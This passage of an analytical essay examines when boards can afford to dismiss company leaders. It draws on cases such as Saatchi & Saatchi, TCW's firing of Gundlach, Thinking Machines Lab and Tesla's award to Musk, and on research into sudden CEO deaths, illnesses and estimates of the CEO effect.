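The two Market Basket dismissals are not independent either, because the directors in 2025 had studied what happened in 2014 and planned around it. Journalists mostly cover dramatic confrontations, so two reversals in five famous cases are almost no evidence of how often boards have to back down.

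## Leaders who can leave for a rival and take people with them

Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff only after the board had dismissed Sam Altman. Some leaders have somewhere to take their staff before any dispute begins. In advertising, fund management and AI research, much of a company's value lies in its staff and its clients' goodwill, and both can move to a competitor within weeks. A leader who could take staff and clients along has power over the board while still in the job.

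### Power before anyone leaves

Suppose a fund manager's work brings his firm 100 a year in fees. If he left, clients paying 60 would stay with the firm, and he would earn 25 elsewhere. Together, he and the firm are better off by 15 if he stays (100 − 60 − 25). If they split that gain evenly, he gets 32.5 (25 + 7.5).

Now suppose he finds a backer and could take his analysts and more of the clients with him. If he left, the firm would keep only 40 and he would earn 40. Staying together is worth 20 more than splitting up, and he gets half of that, which brings his pay to 50. That is 17.5 more than before, though he hasn't left and works no better. Each client he could take raises his pay both by improving his alternative and by worsening the firm's.

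A leader who could take people to a rival could also ask the board to drop a complaint or let him choose his own deputies, and the directors would have the same reason to agree as if he had asked for money.

The backer needs enough money to pay a team before new clients arrive. The analysts must be willing to go, and the clients able to end their contracts at short notice. A manager who has signed an enforceable promise not to compete may also have to wait a year or more, by which time his clients will have settled into working with someone else.

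### Saatchi & Saatchi loses its founder and its clients

Maurice Saatchi and his brother Charles had built Saatchi & Saatchi into one of the world's best-known advertising agencies. But The Independent reported that by late 1994 the company's shares had lost 97 percent of their value since just before the 1987 crash. Shareholders representing about 30 percent of the company campaigned to remove Maurice Saatchi as chairman. David Herro, the American fund manager who led them, called him a "brilliant ad-man" but thought he had no head for business. The board ousted him on 16 December, and he left the company in January.

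Charles Scott, the chief executive, reportedly said that losing three big accounts to a new Saatchi agency would make little difference, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacked Saatchi Brothers May Start Own Ad Agency*. Within about a month, Jeremy Sinclair, whom the board had just made acting chairman, resigned along with two other senior executives, David Kershaw and Bill Muirhead. British Airways, the confectionery maker Mars and the electrical retailer Dixons all left. Kershaw and Muirhead both had close ties to British Airways, and Marketing Week noted that Kershaw had also spent five years building a relationship with Mars and was close to the head of Dixons.

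The company issued a writ accusing Saatchi of poaching staff and conspiring to injure it. Hours later, he met some of its employees at his London home. He was trying to recruit 40 of the company's staff, most of whom worked on the British Airways account (Shepherd, *Maurice stages a talent raid*). British Airways gave his new agency its £60 million account (Hotten, The Independent).

Six departing clients took an estimated £149 million of billings, the money that clients spend on advertising through an agency. About 30 staff quit during 1995, and the agency made another 16 redundant. The agency was still Britain's largest, and its billings rose by 5 percent to £308.6 million in the year to September, according to Marketing Week's *Tempestuous times fail to knock Saatchi from top agency position* (1995). That total overstates how well the agency did after Saatchi's removal, because the year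 began before he left. Adam Crozier, its joint managing director, put the British losses at £100 million, against £79 million of new business. A higher estimate of the losses, £177 million, included international work that the London office had coordinated (Marketing Week's *16 staff are axed as part of Saatchi rationalisation*).

Some of the agency's growth came from Camelot, which ran the National Lottery. Kershaw had helped win that account, but it stayed when he left. Clients do not always follow the people who brought them in, and a board that assumes they will may give in too easily.

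### TCW buys a replacement team first

TCW, a Los Angeles investment firm, managed about $110 billion in 2009. Its chief investment officer, Jeffrey Gundlach, oversaw more than 60 percent of that and led a bond team of 65. TCW had already lost a group of managers, including Howard Marks, who quit in the 1990s to found Oaktree, which was managing about $67 billion by 2009 (Petruno (2009)).

TCW believed Gundlach was about to do the same, and said later that he had threatened to leave and take his staff. Eric Jacobson, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thought a sudden departure could have set off a "disastrous" flight of clients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TCW ousts star fund manager Jeffrey Gundlach*. Marc Stern, TCW's chief executive, acted first. On 4 December 2009, TCW dismissed Gundlach and announced it was buying Metropolitan West, a rival bond manager with about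 $30 billion in assets. Metropolitan West's chief investment officer, Tad Rivelle, would run the bond business once the purchase closed (TCW (2009)).

Market Basket's directors tried in 2025 to prevent a walkout, whereas TCW expected one and arranged to do without the people who left. In the comparison set out earlier, TCW accepted a high chance of a walkout (p) and reduced the damage it would do (L).

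Within weeks, more than 40 of Gundlach's team had left TCW to join his new firm, DoubleLine, which Marks and his partners at Oaktree helped to set up. Clients withdrew about $25 billion from TCW. The firm reported $115 billion under management at the end of January 2010, slightly more than before the dismissal, but about $31 billion of this came from its purchase of Metropolitan West (Los Angeles Times' *TCW clients pulled $25 billion after firm fired star bond manager* (2010)).

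Gundlach had overseen at least $66 billion. Even if all the withdrawals came from his portfolios, more than $40 billion stayed with TCW under managers the clients had not chosen. Metropolitan West's good record probably helped. Its main bond fund ranked in the top 9 percent of its category over three years, though Gundlach's equivalent fund ranked in the top 1 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *Defiant Gundlach*. Some clients may have stayed because moving a pension fund's money takes time, so we can't tell how many stayed because of Metropolitan West.

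Despite the preparation, TCW lost Gundlach's team and had to buy a whole company to replace it. Stern had no regrets seven months later, but he admitted that TCW had been lucky to find a ready replacement (Los Angeles Times' *TCW under pressure to perform after split*). Most boards that want to dismiss a star will not find a well-regarded local rival for sale.

A year after TCW dismissed Gundlach, most of the $25 billion that had left the firm had not gone to his firm, DoubleLine. DoubleLine then managed about $6.8 billion, and some of that may have come from new clients. Evidently a dismissal can frighten away clients who don't want to follow the person dismissed. Both firms later grew. InvestmentNews' *TCW fund assets double to $40B since Gundlach's departure* put DoubleLine at $35 billion and TCW at $128 billion. But TCW and Metropolitan West had together managed about $140 billion before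 the dismissal, so the combined firm had still not made up the loss.

In court, TCW accused Gundlach of stealing trade secrets to start his firm, DoubleLine, and he replied that TCW had dismissed him to avoid paying him. In September 2011 a Los Angeles jury found that he had breached his duty to TCW but awarded TCW no damages for the breach. It awarded him and his colleagues $66.7 million in unpaid compensation. The two sides settled on undisclosed terms that December, when DoubleLine had been in business for two years.

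Neither Saatchi nor Gundlach got his job back, and neither much needed it. A good outside option makes dismissing a leader more damaging to the firm, but it also gives him less reason to fight for reinstatement, as it does staff who can join him at the new firm. OpenAI's employees had an offer to join Altman at Microsoft and still demanded his return, perhaps because they held OpenAI shares that they could not take with them.

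### How well stars travel

A rival makes a star an offer because it believes the star will do as well there. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) tested this belief on leading security analysts, who research companies for investors. An earlier version, by Groysberg and Nanda, describes the data as covering investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts' performance fell as soon as they changed employers and stayed lower for at least five years. The fall was steepest among those who moved alone or went to a weaker firm. Analysts who moved to an equally capable firm did worse for only two years. Those who brought teammates or moved to a better firm showed no significant decline.

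Part of what looks like a star's talent comes from their colleagues and firm. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, disputes the idea that an outstanding professional at Goldman Sachs could move to Morgan Stanley "without missing a beat". This evidence suggests that boards have more to fear from losing a team than from losing only its leader.

The analysts did not move at random. An analyst is most likely to attract offers after an unusually good run, and their performance would probably have declined somewhat even if they had stayed. The difference between analysts who moved alone and those who moved with colleagues is harder to explain by luck, since both groups had done well before they moved, but a bank that hires an entire team may also give it more money and support. Security analysts also publish research under their own names, which makes their performance easier to judge than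 a chief executive's.

In *Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms*, Marx and Timmermans (2017) found in Danish employment records that people who changed employers with colleagues earned more than those who moved alone. Employers seem to see some value in a team that already works well together.

A star executive who would leave without his team can still make a credible threat to go. If a rival wrongly believes that he will excel anywhere, it will offer him a fortune and he can use that offer against his board, though the rival bears most of the cost of the mistake.

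### What the law lets them do

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor, or start one, for some time after leaving an employer. California has refused to enforce most of these promises since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code makes them void, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. TCW therefore had to rely on trade-secret law and on Gundlach's duties while he still worked there. Since 2024 the state has also barred employers from trying to enforce a void clause, even if the employee signed it outside California.

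The United States has no general federal ban on non-compete clauses. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have outlawed nearly all new ones. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The commission can still challenge particular clauses, but whether a clause is binding depends mostly on state law, which varies widely. Florida passed a law in 2025 that lets employers hold some highly paid staff to non-competes of up to four years.

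Non-compete clauses make employees less likely to leave. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) compared American states that changed how readily their courts enforced these clauses. Where enforcement became stricter, fewer employees left, especially in knowledge-intensive occupations, and fewer people started companies. Established firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more.

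In *CEO Noncompete Agreements, Job Risk, and Compensation*, Kini, Williams and Yin (2021) found that boards were more likely to force out chief executives who had signed enforceable non-competes. This is what one would expect if boards hold back for fear that a dismissed leader will join a rival. But companies choose whom to ask for a non-compete, and a board that insists on one may be tougher in general.

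### Thinking Machines and the market for AI researchers

Mira Murati had been the first to sign the OpenAI staff's threat to quit. In January 2026 she faced a similar dispute from the other side, as chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up that investors had valued at about $12 billion. Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, met her alongside two colleagues who wanted him to have more power over decisions. Murati asked him why he had not been doing his job and dismissed him two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* (2026).

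Murati announced the dismissal at a staff meeting. Before it ended, two more researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned on the company's Slack channel (The Decoder). OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired all three. By the next day at least two others were reportedly leaving, one for OpenAI.

The two sides disagree about why Zoph was fired. Murati told staff that there had been problems with his performance and conduct. Zoph says the company never gave him either reason and fired him only after learning that he would be leaving. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, said the move had been "in the works for several weeks" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026)). If she was right, the dismissal did not cause the departures, though it may have hastened them.

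*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) suggests several reasons why staff left. Established laboratories could pay more in cash, offered shares that staff might sell sooner, and had far more computing power. Some employees also found the start-up's product plans unclear. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff said the moves had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also suspected Simo of trying to spoil the start-up's fundraising. That is only a suspicion, but a rival may well hire people partly to hurt the company they leave.

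Murati had a successor ready and appointed Soumith Chintala as chief technology officer on the day Zoph left. There was no general revolt. In July the company released Inkling, an AI model trained from scratch (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). Before the January departures, the company had been discussing a valuation of $50 billion. In September it was in talks to raise money at $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That was less than it had hoped for but more than three times its 2025 value.

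People kept leaving, though. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, stepped down in July, saying that stress and illness had become too much for her health. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining the company (Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). By November a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to a Russian news report, Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Zoph also soon left OpenAI, moving to Google in August (IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026)).

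Murati, as chief executive, was dismissing a subordinate, which is easier than a board dismissing a chief executive. But a board at such a company would face the same labour market, where rivals can hire away researchers a few at a time for months after everyone has accepted the dismissal.

### Musk's threat from inside Tesla

Elon Musk got a large concession from Tesla, the carmaker he runs, without leaving it. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25 percent of the votes, nearly double his stake at the time. Without that share, he would "prefer to build products outside of Tesla". He wanted "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned" (Fortune (2024)). In July 2025, when he owned 13 percent, he told investors he feared that activist shareholders could easily oust him, but he accepted that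 the board should be able to fire him if he went "crazy", according to Fortune (2025).

That September Tesla's board proposed awarding Musk shares worth up to about 12 percent of the company. He would earn them in twelve parts over ten years, and only if Tesla met a series of operating or profit targets while its market value rose from about $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion. The full award would be worth about $1 trillion and give him roughly the voting power he had asked for. To earn the last two parts, he would also have to draw up a framework for his succession.

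The board argued that Musk would get nothing unless shareholders gained first, and that Tesla's plans for robots and self-driving cars depended on him. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders in a letter that Musk might give up his post if they rejected the award. On 6 November 2025, shareholders approved it with more than 75 percent of the vote. Musk could vote his own shares, which by then were about 15 percent of the total.

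ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise large investors on how to vote, had opposed the award. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also voted against it, objecting to the award's size, the dilution of other shareholders, and the failure to reduce Tesla's dependence on one person.

There were good reasons to doubt that Musk would leave. At a market value of $1 trillion, his 13 percent of Tesla was worth $130 billion, so if his departure cut the share price by a tenth, he would lose $13 billion. His duties as chief executive also limited what he could take elsewhere, and governance experts said that developing AI outside Tesla might breach them (BusinessLIVE, 2024).

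Musk's threat to build AI outside Tesla was credible because he had founded xAI in 2023, and it already had staff and money. But he was therefore building AI outside Tesla before he threatened to, and the award did not oblige him to stop or to give Tesla a fixed share of his time.

Whether the award was worth its price depends heavily on whether Musk would have stayed without it. Suppose Tesla reaches $8.5 trillion and issues all the shares, leaving other shareholders with 88 percent of the stake they would otherwise have owned. They come out ahead if Tesla would have been worth less than about $7.5 trillion without the award. A shareholder who expected Musk to leave and the company to stagnate could therefore consider the award cheap. But if he would have stayed and done the same work to protect the value of the shares he already had, the other shareholders would have given up about $1 trillion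 for nothing.

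## Measuring a leader's worth from sudden deaths and illness

Tesla's shareholders had to vote on Elon Musk's award without knowing what the company would be worth under somebody else. A board considering whether to dismiss its chief executive has the same problem. Comparing companies before and after a change of leader is a misleading way to measure the leader's worth, because boards choose when most of these changes happen.

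Suppose a company that usually earns 10 a year earns only 4 after a bad winter, and the board dismisses the chief executive. The next winter is normal and profits return to 10. The new leader seems to have added 6, though most of the gain came from better weather. Boards that want a new leader often want a new strategy too, as at Apple, which announced factory closures two weeks after the reorganisation that sidelined Steve Jobs.

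In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found that American listed companies changed their policies unusually sharply after a leader left for reasons tied to the company's own circumstances, but not after a departure with an outside cause, such as a death. The changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that directors picked leaders who would make the changes they already wanted.

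Sudden deaths avoid this problem because they remove leaders almost at random. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023, revised May 2026) covers 449 deaths of chief executives at American listed companies between 1980 and 2012. It classes 152 as sudden because nobody had reported any ill health beforehand. Half of these were heart attacks and a quarter were accidents.

Stress from a failing business could have caused some of the heart attacks, in which case the deaths would not be random. But the companies' shares had not done badly in the two years before the sudden deaths. Jenter and his co-authors also left out ten suicides, in case trouble at the company had contributed to them.

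### From a share price to an estimate

An event study measures how investors respond to news. Suppose a company's shares close at $50 on Monday and its chief executive dies that evening. On Tuesday the shares fall to $48, a return of −4 percent, while the market as a whole rises 0.5 percent. The abnormal return is the company's return minus the market's, or −4.5 percent. If the company was worth $200 million, investors think losing this leader has cost them about $9 million.

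News can leak early, and investors can take time to react to it, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days. Jenter and colleagues mostly use four trading days, from the day before the announcement to two days after it. If the abnormal returns on the other three days were −0.2, +1.0 and +0.4 percent, the four-day total would be −3.3 percent.

Some shares regularly rise and fall more than the market, and a more careful benchmark allows for this. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell studied 240 sudden deaths between 1950 and 2009 in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (2017). They used nearly a year of earlier trading to predict how each company's shares would have moved if the chief executive had lived. If the shares in the example usually moved 1.4 times as much as the market, they should have risen by 0.7 percent on Tuesday, so the abnormal return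 would be −4.7 percent. The choice of benchmark rarely matters much over a few days, and Jenter's team got similar results with both.

The abnormal return estimates how much more or less the company is worth under a successor, after paying for the change (S − c in the earlier comparison), than under the old leader (V − h). Investors make this estimate, so it measures how indispensable they believed the leader was.

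It also leaves out any value the leader was keeping for himself. Suppose a chief executive produces 20 more than the next best candidate but takes 15 of that in extra pay. Without him, the company would produce 20 less, but shareholders would lose only 5. In practice, pay seems to explain little of the reaction. In the 48 cases with usable figures, the change in annual pay after a sudden death averaged 0.05 percent of the company's market value, so even ten years of it would total only 0.5 percent.

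### Large losses and large gains

Share prices fell by an average of 1.72 percent relative to the market on the day a sudden death was announced. Over four days, the average fall was 1.02 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Taken alone, these averages suggest that most chief executives are easy to replace.

But some share prices rose or fell far more than the average. Over the four days, a tenth of the shares fell by at least 13 percent and another tenth rose by at least 11 percent. For the same companies in an ordinary four-day period, both figures were about 6 percent. Whether a share rose or fell depended partly on who had died and what kind of company it was.

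| Group | Sudden deaths | Average abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|---|
| All with share prices | 145 | −1.02% |
| Chief executives under 59 | 78 | −3.38% |
| Chief executives over 65 | 24 | +4.39% |
| Founders under 59 | 22 | −5.92% |
| Founders over 65 | 11 | +7.04% |
| Smallest third of companies | 46 | −6.68% |
| Largest third of companies | 45 | +1.64% |
| Listed within about six years | 53 | −4.02% |
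| Listed for longer | 92 | +0.71% |

The losses at small and newly listed companies make sense, because a chief executive makes more of the decisions in a small company and fewer people there could take over. Betzer, Lee and colleagues studied 164 sudden deaths and found that shares fell further when the dead leader had broad, general management skills. Rivals would presumably want such leaders too, so the leaders investors miss most may also have the best job prospects elsewhere.

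The gains after older leaders died are more surprising, because shares would never rise at such news if boards always kept the best available person. The gains depended on tenure as well as age. After allowing for company size and other differences, shares rose by 3.7 percent when the leader was at least 62 and had held the job for 14 years or more, but fell by a negligible 0.5 percent when an older leader had served for less time. Jenter and colleagues think that founders and long-serving leaders are often entrenched, while an older person who arrived recently keeps the job only by being good at it. This fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, in which a chief executive uses a run of good years to get a friendlier board.

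The figure for older founders is based on only eleven deaths, so it could easily be several points too high or too low. All the characteristics together explain at most about a third of the variation in share-price reactions, so a board could learn little about its own chief executive from the table.

A share price can also rise after a leader's death for reasons unrelated to the leader's performance. When Melvin Gordon, the chairman and chief executive of the sweet maker Tootsie Roll, died in January 2015, the company's shares rose by 7 percent, or about $140 million. *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance* (Gilroy, 2016) opens with this case. Carrier Management points out that news reports at the time attributed the rise to hopes of a takeover. Such hopes probably do not explain most of the gains in the larger sample, because companies in it were no more likely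 than similar ones to be taken over in the three years after a sudden death.

### Whether investors guessed right

Investors could be wrong about leaders, so Jenter and colleagues compared the companies' later results with those of other companies of similar size and industry. They measured changes from the last financial year before the death to the second year after it. On average, profits barely changed. But profit margins fell by about 10 percentage points relative to the comparison group in the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions, and rose by about 4 points in the third with the best.

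Survival followed the same pattern. Within three years, companies with the worst share-price reactions had failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and those with the best reactions 5.7 points less often. But only 12 of the 138 companies failed, so the gap of about 14 points rests on very few cases. A falling share price can also make it harder for a small company to raise money, which may have caused some of the failures.

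Still, investors' reactions predicted later profits better than the leader's age, tenure or founder status did. This is good evidence that, at these companies at least, investors could judge fairly well how indispensable a leader was.

Investors also seem to think leaders matter more than they used to. Quigley and colleagues measured the size of the share-price reaction to each death over four days, ignoring its direction. It averaged 3.0 percent for deaths between 1950 and 1969, 5.2 percent for 1970 to 1989 and 7.9 percent for 1990 to 2009. For the average company in their sample, worth $1.3 billion in 2009 dollars, the increase over the sixty years came to about $65 million.

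Part of that rise may have nothing to do with chief executives. Reactions to the deaths of board chairs who were not chief executives also grew between the first two periods, from 2.4 to 4.4 percent. Those reactions levelled off after that, while reactions to chief executives' deaths kept growing, so the evidence for a change specific to chief executives is strongest after 1990.

### Leaders who fall ill

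An illness gives a board time to prepare, but it is harder to study because investors may hear rumours long before any announcement. Apple, for example, did not disclose Steve Jobs's health problems for months, despite widespread rumours. Among the deaths that followed an illness and had share price data, Jenter and colleagues could find an initial announcement for only 80. In those cases, the leader died or resigned an average of 196 days after the announcement.

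Shares fell by about 1 percent when the illness became public, though that could be chance. The 2 percent rise when the leader finally left probably wasn't chance, and investors apparently thought that many sick leaders had stayed too long. Many of these boards waited even though they had months to arrange a replacement and a reason that few people would have disputed.

Hospital stays allow a different test, because the leader usually comes back. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies between 1996 and 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, the company's operating profit as a share of its assets fell by half a percentage point, or 5.8 percent of its usual level. Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the effect.

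Poor company performance might have made the leaders ill, or leaders might have put off treatment until business was slow. The findings still held when the researchers repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, and again using only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment.

Ten days could plausibly have such an effect because people who go into hospital miss much more work than that. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent from work for 39 days in the year, compared with seven for those who had no hospital stay.

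The study measures what happens when a leader is away and usually not replaced. Indispensability depends on how much the firm would lose under the best available successor, who would at least be at work every day. The Danish figure is therefore better evidence of the loss from a gap between leaders, which is part of c, than of how much better the leader is than the alternatives.

### Private companies and start-ups

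Chief executives' deaths do more damage on average in private companies. An earlier paper, *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010), studied 1,015 deaths of Danish chief executives. Operating return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points, from a usual level of roughly 8 percent. The difference in profitability had disappeared by the third year after the death, but the companies never made up what they had lost. Board members' deaths had no reliable effect.

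A leader's death harms start-ups far more. Becker and Hvide's *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022) examines nearly 1,500 deaths of entrepreneurs in Norway. Small start-ups often closed, while larger ones survived but grew much less, with sales about 60 percent lower on average. Becker and Hvide attribute this to what was special about the entrepreneur, not to the disruption of changing leaders. University of Warwick researchers described an earlier sample of 341 firms, most of which showed no sign of recovering after four years. But these firms had an average of two employees in their first year, so the founder was often half the workforce.

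Young companies struggle to replace early employees as well as founders. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) compared about 25,000 American start-ups that lost a member of their first-year team to an early death with similar start-ups that did not. They counted up to three people at each start-up as founders, mainly the highest earners present from the start, and everyone else hired in the first year as early joiners.

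The death of one early joiner cut employment and revenue by about 6 percent, and the firms had not recovered ten years later. Firms recovered within two or three years when someone hired in the second year died. A founder's death was more likely to close the company. Choi's team think that the first employees hold much of a firm's working knowledge. If so, a walkout by early staff would be especially damaging even if the leader stayed.

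### Why the estimates differ

At first sight, these losses seem hard to reconcile with the American evidence on listed companies. In a panel of 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce found no unusual change in growth, investment, debt or profit after a leader's death, health problems or ordinary retirement. Small (2011) posted their own summary of these earlier results in *Managers Who Lack Style*.

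This is partly because opposite effects cancel out. Average profits also stayed the same after the American deaths from 1980 to 2012, although some companies did much better afterwards and others much worse. Fee and colleagues looked for unusually varied changes in policy and found none, but they studied only 109 deaths and combined sudden ones with those that followed an illness. Jenter's team found more varied profits only after sudden deaths, so combining the two kinds could have hidden the effect.

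Gains and losses from leaders' deaths may be less likely to cancel out in private companies, where the person in charge often owns the business. Such owners pay for their own mistakes, so fewer of them may stay on while doing harm. If most of the leaders who die were good at the job, their deaths will hurt companies on average.

Company size matters too. Norwegian start-ups with a handful of staff lost most, and share prices fell furthest at small American companies. But the Danish deaths hurt profits at companies of every size. INSEAD (2020) calls the firms in the later Danish study small and medium-sized, so the largest Danish companies may still have been small by American standards.

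The supply of successors also matters. Sauvagnat and Schivardi (2023), in *Are Executives in Short Supply?*, used Italian social security records to measure how many suitable executives worked in the same industry near each company. An executive's death did lasting harm only where suitable executives were scarce. Companies there also hired less educated replacements. An executive who would be replaceable in Milan could therefore be indispensable in a small town. Large listed companies can recruit from much further away, which may be another reason their average loss is small.

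None of these samples has many companies like OpenAI or Nvidia. The typical American company that suddenly lost its chief executive had assets of about $82 million. The board of a giant company should therefore take little reassurance or alarm from this evidence about small ones.

### What a death leaves out

A board planning a dismissal, unlike one facing a sudden death, can wait until it has a successor ready, so the change of leader itself may harm the company less. In Italy, even planned retirements reduced the return on assets by half a percentage point for two years where executives were scarce, but this effect was weaker than that of a death, according to Bocconi University's summary of the research.

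In other ways a dismissal can cost a company far more than a death, because a dismissed leader can lobby the directors, join a rival or ask the staff to follow. In the earlier example, the company was worth 85 under its leader and 90 under a successor if all the staff stayed. His death would therefore raise the shares by about 6 percent, but a 10 percent chance of a walkout was enough to make dismissing him a mistake.

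Jenter and colleagues treat a rise in the share price after a leader's death as a sign that the board had failed, by either keeping the wrong person or paying too much. This is often reasonable, especially when the leader was old and had been in the job for decades. But the rise alone does not prove that the board failed if, as Shleifer and Vishny argued, dismissing the leader would have driven away staff and customers who stayed after he died.

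Quigley and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Hayes and Schaefer, who found that share prices reacted worse when a chief executive left for another firm than when one died suddenly. Hayes and Schaefer argued that this was because leaders hired by other firms are better than average. Investors may also have expected some of these leaders to take staff or customers with them, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

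An earlier version of *Are Executives in Short Supply?*, by Schivardi and Sauvagnat, found that after an executive died, the company's other executives became more likely to leave too, particularly those with degrees. Unlike Market Basket's staff in 2014, they could not demand their leader's return.

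## Evidence from performance and dismissal records

Records of profits and leadership changes cover thousands of companies over several decades, whereas studies of sudden executive deaths can draw on only a few hundred. Researchers have used these records to estimate how much a company's results depend on its leader and how readily boards replace leaders who perform badly.

### How much of the difference leaders explain

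Researchers use variance decomposition to work out how much of the variation in many companies' yearly profits the year can explain, then the industry, then the company, and last the chief executive. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, illustrate the last step with imaginary leaders whose expected score is about 6, given the year, the industry and the company's history. A leader who scores about 6 every year adds nothing to the "CEO effect", while one who always does clearly better or worse adds to it.

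Lieberson and O'Connor first tried this in 1972, on 13 industries over 20 years. They found that leaders mattered more in industries that grew fast or advertised heavily than in commodity industries. But few companies then used the title of chief executive, so Lieberson and O'Connor counted a new leader whenever the president or the chairman changed. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, think this almost certainly caused many errors. Most later estimates of the chief executive's share of the variation in performance are near 15 percent. In Crossland and Hambrick's American data from 2007, for example, the chief executive explained 13 percent of the variation in return on assets, the company 19 percent, the industry 12 percent and the year 4 percent, leaving 52 percent unexplained.

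Quigley and Hambrick studied 2,732 chief executives at 1,015 American companies between 1950 and 2009. The share of variance in return on assets that they attributed to the CEO doubled, from 7.8 percent in the first twenty years to 15.7 percent in the last twenty. Returns also varied about three times as widely by the end, so the CEO's effect in percentage points grew even more. If the whole measured effect was real, a leader better than about five in six others was associated with roughly 1 extra percentage point of return on assets in the 1950s and 1960s, and 4.6 points after 1990. Share prices also reacted more strongly to leaders' deaths over time, which is further evidence that leaders' effect grew.

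### The dispute about luck

Leaders in Quigley and Hambrick's data appear for only five or six years on average. If a thousand people each roll a die five times, some will average 5 and others 2, and a variance decomposition would attribute the difference to the people rather than to chance.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested how much of the measured CEO effect could be due to chance. He kept the real companies, leaders and years but replaced the profits with random numbers, so the true CEO effect was zero. The method still produced an average effect of 13.3 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for the real profits. He subtracted the random-data effect from the real-data effect and concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent was clearly distinguishable from chance.

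Quigley and Graffin repeated the test and got 11.0 percent from random numbers. Their sample had 20,348 yearly results and 2,228 more chief executives than companies. Sorting random numbers into that many extra categories will "explain" about 2,228/20,348 of the variation, or 11 percent.

But they objected to the subtraction because real profits are not all noise, so the extra categories have less noise to absorb. The standard statistical correction for the number of categories reduced the effect in random data to zero, but it reduced the effect in real data only from 18.0 to 13.0 percent. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much leaders' averages differ beyond what yearly noise would produce.

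| CEO effect on return on assets | Simple method | Multilevel model |
|---|---|---|
| Quigley and Hambrick, 1950–1969 | 7.8% | 13.8% |
| Quigley and Hambrick, 1970–1989 | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Quigley and Hambrick, 1990–2009 | 15.7% | 22.9% |
| Fitza, real profits | 17.7% | – |
| Fitza, random numbers | 13.3% | – |
| Quigley and Graffin, real profits | 18.0% | 21.8% |
| Quigley and Graffin, random numbers | 11.0% | 0.1% |

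Quigley and Graffin conceded that earlier work using the simple method had overstated the effect. They also accepted that they had not accounted for luck that lasts a leader's whole tenure. Mary Barra, for instance, took over General Motors just as it faced a recall over faulty ignitions that resulted from earlier decisions. They expected such luck to cancel out across many leaders, because it hides ability as often as it exaggerates it.

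That last argument fails if luck is unrelated to ability. Suppose half of leaders raise results by 3 and the other half lower them by 3, and that lasting luck, independent of ability, also adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. A quarter of leaders will then score +6, a quarter −6 and half zero. The scores of those at zero no longer show whether they raise or lower results, yet the variance has doubled from 9 to 18.

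Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect was almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method he used. That seems to understate the effect. *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* (Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt, 2023) used a multilevel model that allows one year's results to carry over into the next, and found that leaders still made a difference beyond chance.

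They also judged the largest estimates to be spurious. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) had introduced the technique that produced these estimates in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) had confirmed the high figure in a much larger sample in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, but a flaw in the technique would affect a sample of any size.

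### Tests that follow people or predict results

Another approach is to follow executives from one employer to the next, since an effect that appears at both companies is probably due to the executive. Bertrand and Schoar did this in 2003 and found that executives had large effects on company performance and policy. But Jenter and colleagues note that Fee, Hadlock and Pierce could not reproduce the result in a larger sample.

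A board deciding whether to keep a leader needs to predict future results. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* tested whether knowing who led a company improved predictions for data the computer models had not seen. Across 1,245 companies, 1,779 chief executives and nearly a hundred models, knowing the leader added little. This weakens the case for a large, stable CEO effect, though a company's own record may already reflect much of its leader's contribution, especially since the average company in the sample had fewer than two leaders.

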